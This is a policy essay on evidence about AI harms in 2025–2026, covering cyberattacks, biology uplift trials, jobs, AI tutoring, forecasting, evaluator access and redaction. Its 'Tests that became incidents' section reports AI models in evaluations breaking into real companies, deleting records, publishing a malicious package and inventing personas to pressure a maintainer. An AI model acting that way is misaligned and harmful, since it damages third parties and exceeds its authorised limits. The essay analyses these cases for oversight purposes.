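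British data show that more capable models do not automatically bring more serious attacks. The NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025 (Security On Screen's *NCSC*) and 80 in the year to August 2026 (ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*), a fall of 61% in the year when models first completed the test networks. Better defences, luck or a change in how officials classify incidents could each explain the fall. The later period also ended just before the rise the NCSC reported in the autumn.

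The NCSC's forecast of May 2025 correctly predicted more attacks by familiar methods, and the familiar defences still work against those. Britain has since announced £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in important systems, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. In Japan, the head of the ruling party's cybersecurity body declared a "national cyberspace emergency" on 9 October, when the wave of attacks was already under way.

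On 3 November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, forecast that Britain would probably face AI attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. About a month later, Engadget reported that an AI-powered hack had disabled some of the British welfare department's online services for days. Whether those services count as critical infrastructure is debatable, but people who depend on benefits would probably say they do.

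### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Researchers have since tried to check this with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help.

| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Written answers | Experts gained 0.88 points out of 10 and students 0.25, neither statistically significant |
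| RAND, January 2024 | 12 teams of about three | Written plans | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | About ten in each group | Written plans | Average score of 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% with the internet alone |
| Randomised trial, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished the main tasks with AI and 6.6% without |

The first two studies, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) and RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), tested models that are now far out of date. Their results were reassuring about those models but gave no indication of when that would change. By May 2025, Anthropic's small trial had found a large difference, which contributed to the company's decision to turn on its ASL-3 safeguards. In December 2025, DSIT reported that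 AI systems were outperforming researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't do.

A later trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), seemed to point the other way. Researchers randomly assigned novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants spent weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that were a safe substitute for dangerous work. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

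Written tests and laboratory work can give different results because they measure different things. A written test shows what a model knows when asked a clear question, and an expert who grades a written plan doesn't see whether its author could do the work. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, and then carry out the advice by hand. A single difficult stage can also cancel out much of the model's help. If only 10% of novices have the manual skill for one stage, no more than 10% can finish the whole sequence, however good the advice on the other stages.

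The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears, because so few people succeeded that even a large effect would have been hard to detect. Had AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. People with AI also did better on four of the five individual tasks. On one, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, though that difference could be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial help).

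This also means the trial and the British government's finding may both be right. People could complete more single tasks with AI help and still rarely finish a long sequence.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. By then developers had replaced the models it tested, so a government that waited for the results would still not have known how much newer models help.

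Policymakers and companies acted before the evidence was conclusive. Several developers added safeguards in 2025, and that July the US government's AI Action Plan recommended that institutions with federal research funding use only DNA suppliers that screen their orders. No biological attack is publicly known to have depended on AI, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the kinds of activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It is therefore too early to say whether the precautions were timely or premature.

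### Tests that became incidents

In 2026, models caused real harm while developers were testing whether they could do so. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

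The Claude models were doing exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because an outside company had set up the exercises wrongly. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

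Anthropic first explained these incidents as operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed what it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

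AISI also had an incident. It had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 test runs. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left.

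In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Both inquiries found faults in the exercises as well as in the models. AISI's exercise misled some agents into treating the task as unsolvable within its limits, though others broke the limits even when they had everything they needed. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. Bloomberg's editors therefore had some grounds for attributing such incidents mostly to poor engineering. But the engineering faults would have mattered less if the models had stopped when they saw signs of a real company.

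Tests gave little specific warning. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not reveal misconduct this serious, and that it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It had seen milder misconduct, such as Mythos Preview searching a computer's running programs for passwords. On 21 July, four days before its own incident began, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its tests of cyber ability. AISI says it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

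People were also slow to notice harm that had already happened. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, but Anthropic found out only in August, about seven months later, while collecting records for METR, which it had asked to investigate. The break-in had gone unnoticed because the company had not been searching for such cases. After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious.

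The incidents did improve later tests. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These rates come from a simulation and may not carry over to real systems. On 28 September, using a kind of test that nobody had before July, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

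The responses all came after the harm. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent as it works. Anthropic has tightened its monitoring and its requirements for outside testers. ICAEW, the accountants' institute, reports that the NCSC published advice on managing the risks of AI agents after AISI's report. OpenAI paused some of its work, and California sued OpenAI and proposed stricter rules.

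### Jobs and schools

The effects of AI on work and education are spread over millions of people, unlike a break-in, which has a date and a victim. Even with more evidence, it may remain unclear what those effects are.

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In November 2026 unemployment was 4.0%, although hiring had stalled and employment had fallen by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The forecast runs to 2030, so the low rate doesn't refute it yet.

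The national rate is also poorly suited to detecting what Amodei described. If young workers in exposed occupations were 2% of the workforce, the 15% fall that the United Nations panel cited would remove 0.3% of all jobs, which ordinary monthly changes could easily hide.

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers typically lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may stop hiring, which layoff counts don't include. Goldman also estimates that there are 319,000 more construction jobs linked to data centres than the earlier trend would have produced, though laid-off workers such as graphic designers can't easily move into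 them.

All these figures can be correct at once. An official worried about total unemployment has little reason to act so far, while one worried about graduates seeking a first job has more. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner responded to the uncertainty with a bill that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI. This would improve the count, though companies would still have to decide which layoffs AI had caused.

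Education has better evidence, since researchers can randomly decide who gets an AI tutor. Three trials reported in 2026 nevertheless reached different results:

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Eight weeks with Google's tutor, led by teachers | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | 18 middle schools in Tennessee using Khan Academy | Small gains, much the same with an AI tutor as without |
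| Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | 30 instructors at an American university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

The first and last effects are both large. If scores follow a bell curve, the first would move an average student from the 50th percentile up to about the 60th, and the last would move one down to about the 36th.

The trials tested different things. In Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions, so pupils used the tutor, but pupils in Tennessee seldom did. The Tennessee result is therefore better evidence of whether pupils will use an AI tutor than of what they would learn from it. University students could choose how to use theirs, and some may have let it do work they needed to practise, though a fall in grades alone can't show that this was the reason. Google was also evaluating its own product. The stronger pupils gained most,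 so a tutor that raises the average may widen the gap between pupils.

An education minister could reasonably conclude that teachers should lead the use of such tutors. Averaging the three results would be a mistake, because the average would not describe any actual school. The evidence also came too late to serve as a warning, since students had been using chatbots for more than three years by the time the trial results came out.

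### The record of the forecasters

If evidence of harm comes late, policymakers may have to rely more on forecasts. The writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records on other questions) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

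Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count, the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

The exercise is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, and AISI's mistake about Zero Energy fits the same pattern. But Todd scored forecasts of AI's capabilities and revenue, and harm also depends on other things. Serious incidents in Britain fell in the year to August 2026, though someone who had perfectly predicted the leap in hacking ability might have expected them to rise.

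The forecasts also tend to miss together. If progress speeds up unexpectedly, forecasts of test scores, revenue and investment all turn out too low, so a dozen wrong forecasts may reflect a single surprise. If progress slowed, the same forecasters would look too bold. Company leaders' good record may also be partly luck, because they tend to predict fast progress whatever happens, and progress in this period was fast.

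The survey of 272 experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland deals with harm directly. It was a Delphi study, in which experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the others' answers, and may then revise their own. This lets them learn from one another without a loud or famous colleague dominating the discussion. The experts thought that 18 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that cost-effective measures would cut that number to five.

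The study shows which dangers informed people worry about, and it shows that they expect ordinary measures to help a good deal. This can help a government decide what to study or prepare for first. The study can't show how often catastrophes will happen, because nobody can yet check the estimates against events, and agreement after several rounds may just mean people moved towards the majority.

The headline numbers count a risk that falls from 11% to 9% the same as one that falls from 40% to 5%. The definition of a catastrophe also includes losses of $100 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so these figures are not estimates of extinction. Treating the 18 risks as independent would also be a mistake. Eighteen separate 10% chances would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but a single war or runaway system could cause several of them.

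### How long the warnings were

| Warning | What followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC forecast of more attacks, May 2025 | First large attack run mostly by AI, reported in November 2025 | 6 months |
| The same forecast | Marked rise in attacks from September 2026 | 16 months |
| First completed test network, April 2026 | The same rise | 5 months |
| Developers unable to rule out help with biological weapons, May 2025 | No publicly known attack by early December 2026 | 18 months so far |
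| Milder misconduct in tests, but no specific warning | Break-in by a Claude model in January 2026, discovered in August | None |
| Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, May 2025 | Conflicting data in late 2026 | Not yet clear |

The NCSC's forecast was the earliest and vaguest warning of the cyberattacks, with no dates for particular abilities. It was enough for defences that are useful in any case, such as replacing default passwords and keeping backups, and anyone who acted on it in these ways would have been better protected in the autumn of 2026. The more precise test results of April and December came later and, as Haigh acknowledged, led to much the same advice, only with more urgency.

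Other measures need more precise information. A developer has to know which model to hold back, and a legislator who wants to limit a model has to know what it can do. Nobody had that information before the incidents of 2026, and the first useful test came from the harm they caused.

Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models at hacking during 2027, because open-weight models have been four to six months behind the best closed ones. That is enough warning for a company to learn to install fixes within hours, as the NCSC advises, but not nearly enough for a hospital that needs years to replace its old computers. The NCSC advises taking systems offline if nobody can fix or monitor them.

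## Who holds the evidence and who can check it

Some warnings come late because the people who need the evidence can't see it. For example, no outsider could have searched Anthropic's records for the January 2026 break-in by a Claude model before the company did.

### What only developers see

| Evidence | Policy question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| Training data | Did the data include dangerous biology, or the answers to tests the model later passed? |
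| Internal test results | Do the published results fairly represent all the tests the developer ran? |
| Unreleased models | How soon will the public, including criminals, have abilities that a law should cover? |
| Usage logs | How often do people try to misuse a model, and how often do safeguards stop them? |
| Near misses | How often do the developer's controls almost fail? |

Unreleased models can be well ahead of public ones. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The first of these scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

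Near misses are useful evidence because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a developer has one accident and 80 near misses in a year. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is about 0.03 to 5.6 accidents a year, which is too wide to be much use to a regulator. For near misses, the interval is about 63 to 100. If the number of near misses reported fell to 40 the next year, luck would be an unlikely explanation, though staff might have stopped reporting some of them.

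### Levels of access

| Access | What an evaluator can do | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Send requests and read the answers | That a model sometimes does something harmful |
| Special access to the model | Test it before release, with safeguards off and a large computing budget | Whether it has an ability, and how much the safeguards help |
| Model internals and documents | Examine its parameters, training data and internal activity | Something about why it behaves as it does, and whether it recognised a test |
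| Work inside the company | Study unreleased models and logs, and question staff | Whether the company follows its own procedures, and how fast it is progressing |

If a model refuses a dangerous request, a member of the public can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. An evaluator who can switch off the filter can find out, but neither the evaluator nor the public can check whether the company ran all the tests it reported.

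In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Other evaluators get less access; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

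OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and in November the company announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce, another evaluator, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

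Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages may be the only record of a worrying test that nobody wrote up. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

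### Legal protection for outside researchers

Most researchers work outside AI companies and test models as ordinary customers, and companies can ban or sue them for it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for this work. With only the legal protection, a researcher could still lose months of work if the company closed their account.

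Because criminals could pose as researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or that companies give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

A company's promise does not bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy should help someone who tests whether a chatbot leaks other users' data. It less clearly covers someone who tests for racial bias, which isn't a security flaw in the usual sense. A statute could settle this by protecting anyone who avoids harming users, takes no more data than necessary and reports flaws responsibly. Even then, researchers would learn only what they can discover from outside the company.

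### Who pays, who publishes and who redacts

An evaluator with excellent access may still soften its findings if the company pays it or can end its access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company. But Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that the company acknowledged, when announcing the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. Every developer could pay into a shared fund and a separate body could choose the evaluators, so that an evaluator that upset one company would not lose its income.

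METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free tokens, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges points out that tokens are worth money, that METR has only about 35 employees, and that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares its programme to stationing government examiners inside large banks, but Gyges replies that a bank cannot send its examiners away.

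Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it cannot compel Anthropic to do anything. It is harder to judge whether METR is too close to the company. METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast is weak evidence of independence, because investors in a company about to go public may like such news. Its criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is better evidence of independence.

The right to publish has varied even between METR's projects at the same company:

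| METR's work at Anthropic | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|
| Review of the August report's chapter on misalignment, published in October 2026 | Could veto or redact the review |
| Assessment of research acceleration, published in November 2026 | Could redact anything that was not already public |
| Embedded team, announced in October 2026 | No veto, and only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly |

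Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing in the first case and that they changed no conclusions. In the second case, Anthropic redacted a great deal.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined test scores for unreleased models, data on training computation and headcount, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

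METR measured progress using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared the score's growth before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
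| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

Anthropic set its threshold for AI that speeds up research at twice the usual rate of progress. That rate falls within all three ranges, so these data alone could not show whether the company had reached the threshold. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

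Including unreleased models raised the estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, but with substantial uncertainty. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company as a whole could speed up much less. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and does nothing for the other half, such as waiting for experiments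 to finish. The whole then goes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

METR also saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop progress within the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it learned more.

Readers can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators write that Anthropic let them state their main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions mattered, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

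Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster, increasing the risk METR was studying, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a good reason to withhold a training method but a weaker one to withhold a forecast of test scores, since rivals would learn little from it about how to achieve those scores. But outsiders can't judge each redaction without seeing what was removed.

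METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

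METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But the two disagreed about the early warning, which METR thought those models had plausibly triggered. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold.

METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. People who read only Anthropic's report would have had less reason to doubt it.

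### What governments can check

| Body | Resources | Access to models | Response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About eight times the American centre's budget | Companies agree to give it | Can publish and advise |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $10 million a year | Companies agree to give it | Can advise other officials |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, with many other duties | Can demand documents and, in some cases, access to the model | The European Commission can impose fines or restrict the model |

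The British institute has the money to build difficult tests and publishes many of the results, so other countries can use them. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model. The EU AI Office has that power, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Legal power doesn't give the office technical expertise, though. METR says it provides the office with technical assistance, works with the British institute, and belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency. If METR made a mistake, several of the bodies that might catch it could share its assumptions.

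The US government is unusual in that it can act forcefully on evidence it has few means to gather. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic. Under President Trump's executive order, developers may offer 30 days of early access, which is enough time to run an existing test but not to prepare a difficult new one. The British institute, for example, spent five months building its Zero Energy network. Because access is voluntary, the government may also learn the least about the developers with the most to hide.

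Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement to have independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under this agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and cites the promise as one reason for its pilots. Anthropic cites it too, but the two companies give evaluators quite different access. A promise of independent evaluation therefore means little until someone specifies what the evaluators may see.

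Most countries have no body that can test a frontier model. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes to share methods, but Kenya was the only African member. Governments outside such networks depend on company reports and on whatever the British or Americans publish. They now have less to draw on because CAISI, the US body, has stopped publishing its research. A government may also learn from a foreign company that it has been harmed. ITPro reports that the incidents developers admitted after the Hugging Face break-in included the hacking of an Australian government website.

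Smaller countries can still do useful work with public access, such as testing models in their own languages, which British and American evaluators may neglect. Public access does not let them test models that American companies have not released.

### The dispute over cryptography

In December 2026 the conflict between openness and security extended to cryptography, which keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to suspend this research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

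The companies responded on 5 December in OpenAI's *Joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic on recent advances in cryptography*. They wrote that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They announced no pause and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

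Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, answered calls for a slowdown with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She supports careful disclosure of cryptographic weaknesses but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view, though they did not disclose whether they had found the same ones. The case for a pause is that spies could steal each discovery and that people need time to replace the old cryptography.

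How much time they have depends partly on how long their secrets must last. The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a rule for the similar threat from quantum computers. Let *x* be the years that data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the cryptography, and *z* the years until an attacker can break it. The data is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*,

because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs three years to change its systems is at risk if attackers succeed within 23 years. A shop whose payment codes expire in a day has to worry almost entirely about the three years.

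Outsiders have little basis for estimating *z* because the companies and the US government hold the details. A bank in another country has to trust the assurance that there is no immediate threat. The public advice to move to the new standards is still useful to it without the details, which is the best argument for secrecy. But the companies did not name the affected systems, so a bank that cannot replace everything at once has less help deciding what to replace first.

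### Sharing evidence without publishing it

A developer can share evidence privately by having an evaluator check a specific claim. The developer might claim, for instance, that it monitors every agent working on its internal systems. The evaluator examines the confidential records and publishes only whether the claim is true. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design like this. If the developer alone chose the claims, it could avoid the awkward ones, so a regulator or the evaluator should be able to add some.

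An evaluator can also judge whether a company's redactions are justified. In March 2026, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed, among other things, the company's stated reasons for its redactions. Readers still have to trust the evaluator, but they no longer have to rely only on the company's word.

Developers could pool their evidence. American pilots report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. Aviation regulators usually waive penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. An AI version could publish the total number of near misses across the industry. But with so few frontier developers, a company might be able to work out another's figure from the total. If only two companies took part, each could do this by subtracting its own figure.

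A company could publish a digital fingerprint of a forecast and release the forecast itself a year later. Anyone could then confirm that the company had not altered it. This would discourage convenient revisions, but legislators would get the forecast a year late, and the fingerprint can't show that the company believed what it wrote.

Legislators can also demand evidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full METR report. A subpoena does not depend on the company's goodwill, but politicians could leak what they learn or use it against a company they dislike.

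All these designs except the sealed forecast give secrets to more people. METR's *Update on Security at METR* (2026) describes two incidents that year, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. If ten organisations each hold a copy of the same secret, and each has an independent 3% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Giving the secret to only one evaluator would reduce this to 3%, but then no other evaluator could check its work. Developers can limit the copies by making evaluators work on company computers, but the developers may then be able to see what the evaluators are looking for.
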